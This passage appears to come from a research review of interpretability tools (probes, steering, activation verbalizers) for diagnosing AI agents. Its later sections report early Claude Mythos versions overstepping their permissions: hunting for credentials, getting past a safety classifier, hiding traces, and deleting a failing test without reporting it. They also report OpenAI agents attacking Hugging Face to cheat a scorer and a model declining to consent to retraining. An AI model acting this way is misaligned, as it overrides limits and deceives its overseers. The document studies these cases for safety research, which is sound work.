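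The strongest published case for SAE probes in a product comes from the Japanese technology company Rakuten, which uses them to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the system, but Goodfire built the probes and sells interpretability services, so this is the vendor's own account.

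The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model. To protect users' privacy, the team trained the probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. SAE probes missed less personal data in the real messages than probes on raw activations did. The SAE probes reached an F1 score of 96 per cent, against 51 per cent for the same Llama model prompted to do the task. They were also 10 to 500 times cheaper than larger LLMs with similar accuracy.

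The comparison with prompting favors the probes, because only they had training examples. A fairer comparison is with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the team fine-tuned on the task. It matched the SAE probes at finding each item's exact boundaries and did better when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues that probes are still easier to extend, since a company can add a new one without retraining the others.

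Goodfire suggests several reasons why SAE probes beat ordinary probes here but not in earlier studies. The shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger, the dictionary was smaller relative to the activation, and the task was to classify individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the text was also in Japanese, and the SAE probes had no advantage in a separate test on English alone.

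### Probes in production at Google and Anthropic

Google uses activation probes to detect misuse of its Gemini language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying research on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. All the probes it compares work on raw activations, without a dictionary. Running one costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking an LLM to check the prompt.

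Long prompts caused the largest failures. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14 per cent of short attacks but 99 per cent of those in very long prompts. If an attack's 1,000 tokens each score 10 and every other token scores −1, the attack alone averages 10, but a 900,000-token prompt containing it averages about −0.99. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe uses the highest weighted average over ten consecutive tokens, and it missed only 3 per cent of attacks in very long prompts. Training an older design on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

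Even a good probe produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. On short prompts, the preferred probe missed 8.6 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack (an invented rate), a million requests would produce about 91 correct alerts and 7,000 false ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade, in which an LLM checks only the prompts on which the probe is uncertain. The cascade sent under 10 per cent of prompts to the LLM and had a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. The probe still missed 42 per cent of new attacks that another LLM had disguised.

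Anthropic has tested a similar arrangement on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check that combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that ran an LLM classifier on every exchange. In a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service, it flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic. This suggests the system would rarely interrupt users, but it does not show how many attacks the system would miss.

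### Detection without an explanation

A probe's score can alert a developer in time to stop a bad click, but it doesn't show what in the page or the model led to it. Researchers also have to test separately whether the model uses the information a probe detects, as *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) does by adding interventions to its probes of a vision-language model.

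A good detector may not lead to a repair either. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect hallucinations, or made-up statements, but that steering did not correct them in any of the seven models tested. In models with more than 410 million parameters, output confidence detected hallucinations at least as well as the probes did. The probes' main advantage was that they worked before the model had written anything. This matters less for an agent's clicks, because the harness can check the model's confidence in a click before carrying it out.

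Ordinary probes also need labelled examples of the fault. Goodfire could generate them because people know what a phone number looks like. For clicks on missing buttons, the harness can label each click by checking the page's list of elements, but that check already detects the fault without a probe. If the agent has misunderstood its task, there may be no automatic check, and someone has to read and label the trajectories.

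Training a dictionary requires no labels, but choosing a latent to detect a known fault usually does. The dictionary is more useful when the developer has examples of a failure but doesn't know what they have in common. Comparing the latents active on failed and successful steps may suggest a cause nobody had thought to label, as with the question marks in the DeepMind data. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to find a similar flaw in another dataset, where AI-written texts ended in a full stop more often than human ones. They then showed that an ordinary probe could have revealed it too, because the probe scored highest on punctuation across 2.8 million tokens of general text. But one probe mainly reveals the strongest pattern, while separate latents can reveal several. Existing tools also provide labels for many latents. The developer can then test each suggested cause by patching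 or ablation.

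## Why agents that act in many steps are harder to explain

Researchers developed most of these tools on short, fixed prompts, such as a sentence about Mary and John. An agent's prompt is much longer and changes at every step. Aghzal and colleagues tested several of the tools on the missing-button fault from the car dealer example. They argue that the usual methods rest on assumptions that agents often break:

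- A few components, and a few parts of the input, are responsible for the behaviour.
- Researchers can find or build comparable runs to patch between.
- The decision sits at one moment.
- The tool's training data resemble the data on which developers use it.

### The web-agent study

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters and 28 layers. It worked on live websites for up to ten steps per task. The prompt included an instruction in capital letters to choose only from a list of available actions. Each action included a selector, the text that identifies an element on the page. Across 300 episodes, the agent took 2,071 actions, and 32.6 per cent of them were not on the list.

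The most common errors were attempts to use elements such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find". Aghzal and colleagues examined these errors with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers to show the model's leading word predictions there. On faulty steps, the predictions had settled on words like these by layers 21 to 27. At layer 24 the leading prediction was often the Chinese word for "search" before it switched to English, which suggests a general plan to search rather than a misreading of the page.

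The 32.6 per cent may include other kinds of error, since an action with a missing bracket isn't in the list either. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues), an earlier version of the study, calls a missing bracket a surface-level failure. In a trajectory-level failure, every action may be well formed but the plan is wrong. In the paper's example, the task is to find a footballer's statistics on espn.com, but the agent searches Google, clicks on a result and ends up on Wikipedia.

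### The search for responsible components

Aghzal and colleagues looked for components that matter by disturbing one at a time in steps where the agent had chosen a valid action. They multiplied the output of each feed-forward block by ten and added noise to each attention head. Most changes had little effect. Some produced invalid selectors, but these looked different from the agent's natural errors. Amplifying layer 15 turned one valid selector into a string beginning "VA R-1000000000", whereas a typical natural error was "Search make, model, or keyword". Damaging a component until the output breaks doesn't show that the component caused the agent's natural errors.

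The researchers also tried more than 40 combinations of changes. The best one tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the feed-forward blocks in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9 per cent of the faulty actions and broke 2.4 per cent of the valid ones. At the study's fault rate, 326 of every 1,000 actions would be faulty, and this combination would fix 29 of them while breaking 16 valid ones.

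Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many components. Their results fit that conclusion, but scaling whole layers is a coarse test, and interactions or self-repair could hide a smaller circuit.

It was also hard to identify which part of the input was responsible. On steps where the model had written "Search", noise in the task description left the probability of that word at 0.67, while noise in the action list cut it to 0.33. The list matters, but the experiment doesn't show which of its entries or properties led the model to "Search". Restoring the residual stream at layer 27 brought back 0.36 of the probability, but this is the last layer, so its residual stream contains the results of all the earlier ones. Restoring the output of a single attention or feed-forward block brought back less than 0.08.

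The agent also got its valid selectors from different places at different steps. In half of the valid steps, it reused an earlier selector. Noise in the action list didn't change those choices, because the model could copy the selector from its history. In the other half, the list was the only source, and noise did change the choice. A developer who tested only one group of steps would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

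### Pairs of runs that stop matching

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one controlled way, but a valid and an invalid step from real trajectories usually differ in task, page and history. Aghzal and colleagues tried to construct suitable pairs by removing the valid action the agent had chosen and letting it choose again, but it then chose an invalid action only 38 per cent of the time.

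Removing the "Shop" link still lets the agent choose another link on the page. The test shows what the agent does without its first choice, but it doesn't explain why the agent sometimes invents a button.

The two runs then diverge, because a different action changes the history and can lead to a different page. One step later, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 28 per cent of pairs, and about half (0.52) of all the words across the two pages appeared on both. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that researchers can't meaningfully swap activations between the later steps.

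At the first step, the two prompts still differ in only one list entry, so a developer could in principle patch between them in the 38 per cent of cases that produced a fault. But the results would apply only to faults that occur when an option disappears. Developers can also save the prompt from any step and study it as a fixed input. Neither approach shows how an early choice led to a failure several steps later.

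The earlier version of the study discusses the delay between an agent's mistake and the failure it causes. Suppose the agent opens a car dealer's page for people selling their cars at step 2, then tries to click a missing "Search" button at step 6. The activations at step 6 may explain the click, but the mistake that led to it happened at step 2. The earlier version also points out that websites change, so the same computation in the model can succeed one day and fail the next. The activations could then still explain why the agent chose the action, but not why the outcome changed.

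### When the agent decides

To find out when the fault becomes detectable, Aghzal and colleagues trained probes at the end of the prompt, at the start of the selector and at the start of the selector's value. They trained on 1,433 actions and tested on 356 from other episodes. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.80. The signal was stronger at the two later positions.

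Aghzal and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has already committed to the invalid action before it starts writing. The probe could also be detecting pages or tasks on which faults are common, without any commitment by the model. Steering provides a partial test. They turned the probes' weights into steering vectors, applied each one at its own position, and tried five strengths. These are the results with the highest fix rate at each position:

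| Position | Layer | Faults fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 18 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of selector | 17 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Start of selector's value | 18 | 46.3% | 10.1% |

The early direction has some influence on the action, but steering works much better after the model has written its reasoning and begun the action, so the probe that gives the earliest warning is not the most useful for correcting the action.

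"Fixed" means only that the new action is in the list, so the agent may still click something useless. The test was also small, as the reported percentages fit a sample of about 41 faulty and 130 valid steps. With so few steps, the true fix rate could plausibly be from 72 to 93 per cent, and the break rate from 4 to 13 per cent.

### Steering 1,000 actions

Let p be the share of actions that are faulty, f the share of faults that steering fixes, and b the share of valid actions that it breaks. If the developer steers every action, the share of faulty actions afterwards is

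p(1 − f) + (1 − p)b

At the study's fault rate, steering reduces the number of faulty actions per 1,000 from 326 to about 95. But a company would probably not deploy an agent that fails a third of the time. Suppose that a better agent makes 20 faults in 1,000 actions, and that steering fixes faulty actions and breaks valid ones at the same rates as in the study. Steering fixes 17 of the 20 but breaks 7 per cent of the 980 valid actions, or about 69, so the agent ends with about 72 faults. If faults are independent, the share of ten-step tasks with at least one fault rises from 18 to 52 per cent.

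Steering every action helps only if pf is greater than (1 − p)b, which means

p > b / (f + b) = 0.070 / (0.854 + 0.070) = 7.6%

For an agent with rare faults, the strength that fixes the most faults isn't the best choice:

| Steering strength | Faults fixed | Valid actions broken | Faults per 1,000 actions, starting from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 11 |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 35 |
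| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 72 |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% | 306 |

The weakest steering gives the best result here, but it isn't certain to help. Even with no broken actions among about 130, the true break rate could be about 2 per cent, which would add some 20 faults and cancel the benefit.

Steering only the actions that a probe flags would also reduce the damage. If the probe flags a share r of the faults and a share q of the valid actions, the break-even point becomes

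qb / (rf + qb)

Suppose the detector flags half of the faults and a tenth of the valid actions, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.80 allows. Steering only the flagged actions then fixes 8.5 of the 20 faults and breaks about 7 valid actions, leaving about 18 faults. This reduces the total number of faults whenever more than 1.6 per cent of actions are faulty. The calculation assumes that steering works equally well on flagged and unflagged actions, which nobody has tested here.

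For this fault, the harness's check against the list can replace the probe. Rerunning only the invalid actions with steering reduces the faults from 20 to about 3 without putting valid actions at risk. The harness could also have the model generate another action without steering, so steering is worthwhile only if it works better. For faults that this check can't detect, the developer would still need a probe or some other check.

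### A new format for the same list

The original list used JSON. Aghzal and colleagues changed it to a numbered list and reran the same 300 tasks with the same selectors. The probes became much less accurate. The best steering vector fixed 58.1 per cent of faults instead of 85.4, while still breaking 7.0 per cent of valid actions. This raised the break-even fault rate from 7.6 to 10.8 per cent.

An engineer might make such a change to save tokens, and the steering would get worse without an error message. The vector depends only partly on the format, since it still fixed more than half of the faults.

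Aghzal and colleagues also tried an existing dictionary with 131,072 latents, trained on text rather than on agent trajectories. The ten latents that differed most between faulty and valid steps mostly promoted words unrelated to the fault. The researchers suggest that such dictionaries lack features that arise only when a model acts in an environment. Their evidence is limited because they tested only one dictionary, at layer 27, far from layers 17 and 18, where steering worked best.

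### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Even if the format stays the same, an agent's growing history can change what a direction represents. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They gave the model each question with both answers and read the activations at "Yes" or "No". For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the non-factual answer from its score for the factual answer, then summed the differences. If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the non-factual answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the total. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 1, the question adds −2 because the probe now favours the non-factual answer.

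The researchers' first probe failed as soon as a user declared an "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers, so they added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data to find a direction that didn't simply follow the model's behaviour. They then replayed two conversations that the model had not helped write, one about whether it is conscious and one that shows it praising chakras and finally describing itself as a god.

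The new probe still worked on general science questions, but its scores reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's answers changed as well, and its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8 per cent to zero. When the model played both sides of an argument about its consciousness, the probe's scores switched with the role. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations adapt to the role the model is playing, and doubt that its underlying knowledge changes.

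A developer who tested such a probe with general questions late in a trajectory would find nothing wrong, even though the probe might be failing on questions about the agent's task. Steering can be unreliable for the same reason. In one experiment, the same intervention had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. But Lampinen and colleagues studied only a few conversations, mostly dramatic role play, and none involved an agent doing ordinary work. They also didn't establish that the direction they measured causes the model's answers.

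### Whether to call a tool

Some agent decisions are much easier to trace. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model calls an external tool or answers in text. The study gave Qwen3-8B pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. A tool call always starts with the same special token, so the decision is visible in the first token of the answer.

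The tool-call vector is the average difference between paired activations at the last prompt token in layer 24, computed over 300 pairs. On 200 other pairs, adding the vector made the model call a tool on every "discuss"-type request, and subtracting it prevented every call on the other requests. The experiment included only pairs in which the verb changed the decision, so this perfect control is less surprising than it sounds.

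The test more relevant to developers used trajectories from τ²-Bench, a benchmark for conversational agents. The trajectories had up to 15,690 tokens of context and at least 16 tools. Subtracting the same vector prevented 36.7 per cent of tool calls, and adding it caused a call on 70.0 per cent of the turns where the model would have answered in text. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5 per cent of decisions. The vector therefore affects decisions in long trajectories, but much less reliably than on the pairs.

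Gong and colleagues also explain part of how the decision arises. The prompt's template for formatting tool calls makes calling a tool the default, and without the template the probability of a call is close to zero. Verbs such as "discuss" activate latents that suppress this default. Switching off the five strongest of these latents made the model call a tool on 25.5 per cent of the "discuss"-type requests, up from none.

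These results are compatible with the web-agent study. The verb pairs satisfy most of that study's assumptions by design, since the prompts match and the decision has two outcomes and appears at a known token. A web agent chooses among many elements and can invent others. Both studies found a single direction with a strong effect on the behaviour but no small set of components that fully accounts for it. Gong and colleagues found relevant components when they searched for a circuit, but reproducing the decision accurately required computation spread across the model. They also didn't test whether the model chose the right tool or gave it the right arguments.

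A developer may also want to know whether the agent needs a tool at all. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) of Barclays trained probes on dictionary latents to predict this just before each action, and to rate the action's risk as low, medium or high. They used GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B with recorded multi-step trajectories.

The tool-need probe was correct on 75.3 per cent of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4 per cent for Gemma. About half of the steps needed a tool. When GPT-OSS ran on the held-out trajectories, it chose correctly whether to call a tool on 78.6 per cent of steps, so the probe wasn't more accurate overall. But the model skipped 34.2 per cent of the calls it should have made, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these. In the main test, the probe raised false alerts on 23 per cent of the steps that needed no tool.

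The risk probe classified GPT-OSS's actions with 90.3 per cent accuracy, but 88.8 per cent of the actions were low risk, so labelling every action "low risk" would have done almost as well. The probe did find 49 of the 69 high-risk actions, which is more useful to a developer than its overall accuracy.

Probes on the raw activations predicted both risk and tool need better on the held-out trajectories than probes on the dictionary latents. Tatsat and Shater still prefer the dictionary version because an auditor can see from its latents what triggered an alert. This argument is stronger for risk, where several of Gemma's top latents concern passwords and logins, than for tool need, where many of the top latents respond to numbers or punctuation. Removing top latents could change the probe's prediction, but they didn't test whether it changed the agent's action.

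### Comparing thousands of trajectories

Researchers can avoid building matched pairs by looking for patterns across many trajectories. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and compete for territory. They fed the transcripts to a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and tagged the text with the latents of Gemma's dictionary. This method can show what the agent wrote and when that changed, but it doesn't use the activations of the model that played.

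In one training run, the agent learned to send duplicate messages because the reward included 0.02 points for each message. The latents showed that it had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing, and a simple text search confirmed both habits. In another comparison, the latents differed between a successful run and a failing one at training step 6, but the rewards didn't diverge until step 9. The difference came mainly from one latent for correctly using the tool that ends a phase of the game. Counting calls to that tool would probably have revealed the problem just as early, but someone would have had to know to count them.

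Yan and colleagues also grouped related latents and described each group in a sentence. They asked LLM judges which of two excerpts came from later in training. The descriptions significantly improved the judges' accuracy for 26 of 29 groups, compared with 9 of 20 single latents. The descriptions helped people less consistently. One raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points, while another lowered it by 28, partly because some excerpts contained no instance of the behaviour it described.

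Adding ten of the descriptions to the prompt of an untrained agent raised its average score by 14.2 per cent, from 38.20 to 43.65. Yan and colleagues describe ten games with the descriptions and ten without, but their reported t-statistic of 2.91 matches twenty games of each kind. With ten of each, the same averages and spreads give a t-statistic of about 2.1, which is borderline evidence of an improvement. They added all ten descriptions at once, so the test can't show which behaviour helped, and they say causal relationships remain largely untested.

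### Results from small open models

The web-agent results come from one model with 7 billion parameters, so the 0.80 AUROC, the 85 per cent fix rate and the 7 per cent break rate may all be different in a larger model. The fault isn't limited to small models, though. Aghzal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that even frontier models name elements that aren't on the page when they can only click, scroll, type or hover.

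The tool-call vector has more support, since Gong and colleagues tested seven models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. In new areas such as web search and email, it changed all decisions in Qwen3-8B but only 43 per cent in Granite-3.3-8B. They ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off. A model that reasons at length before acting might make the decision during that reasoning, in which case its first token would not show it.

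Larger models may also make some probes less stable. Lampinen and colleagues found that the factuality direction changed little in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, more in the 12-billion version and most in the 27-billion version. If this trend continues, a probe that stays reliable throughout a small agent's trajectory could reverse in a larger one.

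## What developers' internal analyses of frontier agents can show

Usually only the company that trained a closed frontier model can see its activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners, describes what the company found inside early versions of the model when they overstepped their instructions as coding agents. Anthropic believes this behaviour is much rarer and less severe in the final version.

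### The tools and the monitoring

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In some cases they used gradients to find the latents that mattered, much as OpenAI did for its bad completions. They also built steering vectors for emotions from stories about characters who feel them, and for personality traits from prompts asking models to adopt different personalities.

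The activation verbalizer, a newer tool, is a language model trained to turn the activation at a single token into a short English description. The researchers used an earlier version of Mythos Preview itself for this.

To monitor training, they picked out latents for concepts such as deception and cheating, then followed four steps:

1. Sample transcripts from training and record each latent's highest activation in each one.
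2. Flag a transcript if that value is in the top 1 per cent for a reference set.
3. Have a Claude model group the flagged transcripts, and discard the groups where the latent was active for an uninteresting reason.
4. Read the most worrying groups by hand.

The third step is necessary because a latent for deception can also be active when the model reads about deception or writes a story with a liar in it. By design, each latent would also flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 transcripts like those in the reference set.

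The monitoring found real problems. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the agent searched the file system for its task's grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, a bug had left the agent without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt was active as it considered doing so. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many problems the monitoring missed.

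### A search for missing credentials

In a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user asked for a bug fix and a signed commit (a code change with a cryptographic signature). The agent reported that it lacked the credentials to sign, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The agent then searched the file system and running processes for credentials, and tried to extract them from the memory of the process that supervised it.

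A latent for security risks and data leaks activated when the agent first inspected a running process, and more strongly during the memory search. Another, labelled "unsafe and risky code", peaked when the agent suggested reading the supervisor's memory. The verbalizer's output described an attempt to extract secrets and included the word "risky". Latents for persisting after failure and for switching to a fallback method were also active.

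Anthropic concluded that the model represented its actions as unsafe or as crossing a boundary, but found no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong. Its researchers speculate that the drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed the model's assessment of the risk.

### Latents with two opposite effects

If the "unsafe and risky code" latent promoted the search, adding its direction should produce more searching and subtracting it should produce less. The researchers tested this by resampling the agent's behaviour in the same transcript at different steering strengths. Both adding and subtracting the direction made searching less common. When they subtracted it, the agent didn't consider inspecting the processes and pursued the task by ordinary means. When they added a moderate amount, the agent often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. These refusals occurred at strengths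 well below those that made its output incoherent, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

In some other cases, adding a moderate amount of such a direction made the bad action more common, but adding more made it rarer because the model began to refuse. Anthropic thinks these latents represent both the content of a forbidden act and a negative connotation. At low strength, steering would make the idea more salient and the model more likely to act on it. At high strength, the connotation would trigger a "guilt/refusal circuit" that overrides the action.

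A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose the agent acts only if it considers the action and then doesn't refuse:

share of runs with the action = P(considers it) × (1 − P(refuses after considering it))

With invented numbers, the action first becomes more common and then less:

| Steering | Considers the action | Refuses after considering it | Takes the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction subtracted | 10% | 0% | 10% |
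| None | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| A little added | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| More added | 95% | 80% | 19% |

In the credential case, refusals would have to rise fast enough to outweigh any increase in the first column.

The steering results are stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The ten emotion vectors closest to the "unsafe and risky code" direction were all unpleasant and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But those three each had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the direction, so each accounts for less than 2 per cent of its squared length. Vectors for similar emotions probably resemble one another, so the ten matches are probably not independent evidence. A more direct test would be to remove the part of the direction that overlaps with these emotion vectors and check whether the refusals disappear.

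The label describes what the latent responds to, but developers can't use it to predict the effect of steering. A developer who took "unsafe and risky code" to mean a tendency to write such code would wrongly expect adding the direction to increase the searching, and one who took it as a warning would wrongly expect the same from subtracting it. Only experiments at several strengths and in both directions revealed the pattern.

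Subtracting the direction looks like the better repair because the agent carries on with its task. However, the published result comes from one transcript and doesn't show how the same change would affect ordinary coding work. The effects of individual latents also often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so a developer would have to repeat the test after further training.

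Emotion vectors also affected destructive behaviour in ways their labels don't suggest. The researchers cut transcripts just before the agent did something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, and resampled what came next. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration, paranoia or traits such as "perfectionist" made them less common, apparently because the model deliberated more before acting. Without steering, destructive actions also tended to follow higher activation of the positive emotion vectors and lower activation of the negative ones. This agreement between the correlation and the steering results is some of the best causal evidence in the card.

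### Three claims about a cover-up

In another session, the agent lacked permission to edit some files, found a workaround, and set it up to remove its own traces. A latent for concealed or deceptive actions was active as the agent did so. This observation could support three different claims.

The weakest claim is that a latent labelled "concealment" was active. The recorded activations show directly that the latent was active, but its label may be inaccurate even if it scores well on automatic tests.

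A stronger claim is that the model represented its act as concealment. The agent had called its plan "sneaky", and the verbalizer's output included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". But in a code comment, the agent gave the reason for removing the changes as keeping later file comparisons clean, and Anthropic accepts that this is technically plausible. The latent and the verbalizer both depend on the model's activations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

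A third session shows why this second claim needs care. The agent wanted to put a setting in a script, and when a safety classifier blocked it, the agent planned a way around the block. Latents for secrecy and policy violations were active, though the plan's text mentioned neither and the verbalizer's descriptions presented the plan as legitimate. The researchers conclude that the latents tracked the act of getting around a check, not a judgement that doing so was wrong.

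The strongest claim is that representing the act as concealment caused the agent to remove its traces. Anthropic reports no steering test for this cover-up or the other one it describes, so the claim remains untested. The agent could have cleaned up for the reason it gave in its comment, and the latent could have been responding only to code that looked secretive. A researcher could test this by resampling the transcript from just before the clean-up, subtracting the concealment direction in some runs and adding it in others.

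In the other cover-up, the agent had instructions not to read certain database records, but its overly broad query returned the answer to its task. It submitted the leaked value and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion. The agent wrote this reasoning out, so activations weren't needed to discover its motive. But the researchers take the activations as a sign that the leak was an accident, because no worrying latents were active when the agent wrote the query.

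That inference depends on the dictionary's coverage, and another transcript suggests a gap. The agent had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files, but its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention the deletion in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10 per cent of tokens, while the dictionary showed no latent for grading. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer in this case and suspects that the dictionary was too small. However, the prompt had mentioned a reward, so the verbalizer may have picked up a general association with grading instead of a reason for the deletion. The researchers didn't test whether any awareness of a grader affected what the agent did.

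### Descriptions that can be rebuilt but not true

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published Anthropic's method a month after the card, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both models for how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original. Anthropic's shorter account, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, reports that the text also became more informative as reconstruction improved.

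This reward doesn't directly measure whether a description is true. Suppose an activation represents the deletion of a file, and the verbalizer writes "deleting a file to fool the grader". If the reconstructor ignores the last four words, the invented motive doesn't lower the reward. Two models trained together could even use a false phrase as a code for something else. Accurate reconstruction therefore has the same weakness here as it does for dictionaries.

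Anthropic warns that verbalizers can invent details, but treats a concept as well supported if descriptions mention it consistently, especially across several tokens. Checking for consistency helps less against systematic errors than random ones, because a verbalizer might, for example, mention grading whenever an agent deletes a test.

The researchers measured how often the model represented its situation as a test. They found signs of this in 7.6 per cent of its turns in simulated audits, mostly through the verbalizer alone, but in only seven of about 2,700 turns in real Claude Code sessions inside the company. This comparison is a useful check because it shows that the verbalizer doesn't report a test everywhere, though the researchers note that false reports could be more common in real situations with higher stakes. A separate probe for the same concept was noisy and agreed only weakly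 with the verbalizer.

They also tested whether such representations affect behaviour. In an early version of the model, subtracting three vectors related to testing and monitoring moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with users' harmful requests. Random control vectors had weaker or no clear effects. This is evidence that those directions influence behaviour, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence from the verbalizer is accurate.

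There is little outside evidence. The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* claims that the original method's descriptions are "mostly confabulated" and proposes adding a reward for factual accuracy. This reward would address a real gap in the training, but the claim deserves little weight for now because the author says a full paper is in preparation.

### More monitoring and a stronger warning in June

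Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a newer model, describes much broader monitoring. For most of post-training, the researchers ran probes on every transcript instead of a sample. A Claude model acting as an automated investigator then checked worrying transcripts for mismatches between the verbalizer's descriptions and the reasoning written in the transcripts.

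A tool's label could be a poor guide to what it found. A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a coding agent that had copied from a reference solution in the project's history. The task didn't forbid this, but the agent didn't mention it in its final report.

Anthropic also warns more strongly about verbalizers than it did in April, and now says it does not treat their descriptions as "reliable readouts" of the model's thoughts. On their own, the descriptions indicate that the model associates its situation with a concept, but do not establish that it reasons about the concept or acts on it. In one simulated conversation, the model declined to consent to retraining and disavowed sabotage, while the verbalizer produced the phrase "weighing sabotage". The conversation was about the model's objections to retraining, so the topic alone could have produced the phrase, and the researchers caution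 against reading it as the model's own stance.

Some of the card's conclusions go further than this warning allows. In one transcript, the agent stopped a supposedly exhaustive search after a single tool call. The verbalizer's description referred to an exhausted token budget, although the agent had 2.43 million tokens left. Anthropic suggests that this mistaken association partly drove the early stop. That hypothesis is reasonable, but confirming it would require an intervention. The researchers did intervene on awareness of graders, which the April card left untested, and steering against it changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks.

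### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes its investigation of the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research studied it over six days at OpenAI's offices.

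The investigators relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes before it acts). Neither source contained activations. The investigators also interviewed nine researchers, and concluded from all this material that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

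This evidence had its own weaknesses. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR can't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

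In its technical report, OpenAI also describes reviewing chains of thought, actions and outputs, and doesn't mention activations. Its reviewers traced the behaviour to features of the test and of earlier training. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In a new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task, using the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products cut the rate by up to a factor of 100. These experiments were preliminary, but they measured the effect of changing something a developer controls, and did so without identifying any latents.

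OpenAI's main change to its monitoring is to examine chains of thought more widely. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This approach suits the incident because the agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. If the verbalizer's descriptions of the deleted test case are right, the approach would be less useful in cases like that one, where the agent never mentioned grading.

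Activations might have helped the outside investigators check whether the agents' written reasons matched what drove their actions, but the investigators couldn't run the main model. OpenAI told them it had encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers too. With access, they could have recovered one agent's activations by replaying a saved transcript, but about 1,200 agents used the message board, and messages from the others partly explained what each one did.

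## Why explaining a component does not guarantee behaviour on new inputs

Suppose a developer has traced the missing-button fault to a direction in one of the model's layers. Adding the direction causes bad clicks and removing it prevents them. With the direction removed, the agent gets through 1,000 test steps without a bad click. The developer would like to conclude that it won't click missing buttons on new websites either. That conclusion depends on four premises:

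1. The explanation fits the behaviour on the tested inputs.
2. It identifies the real cause.
3. No other route through the model produces the same behaviour.
4. The inputs in deployment resemble the tested ones.

Tests can establish the fit, but they give much weaker support to the rest.

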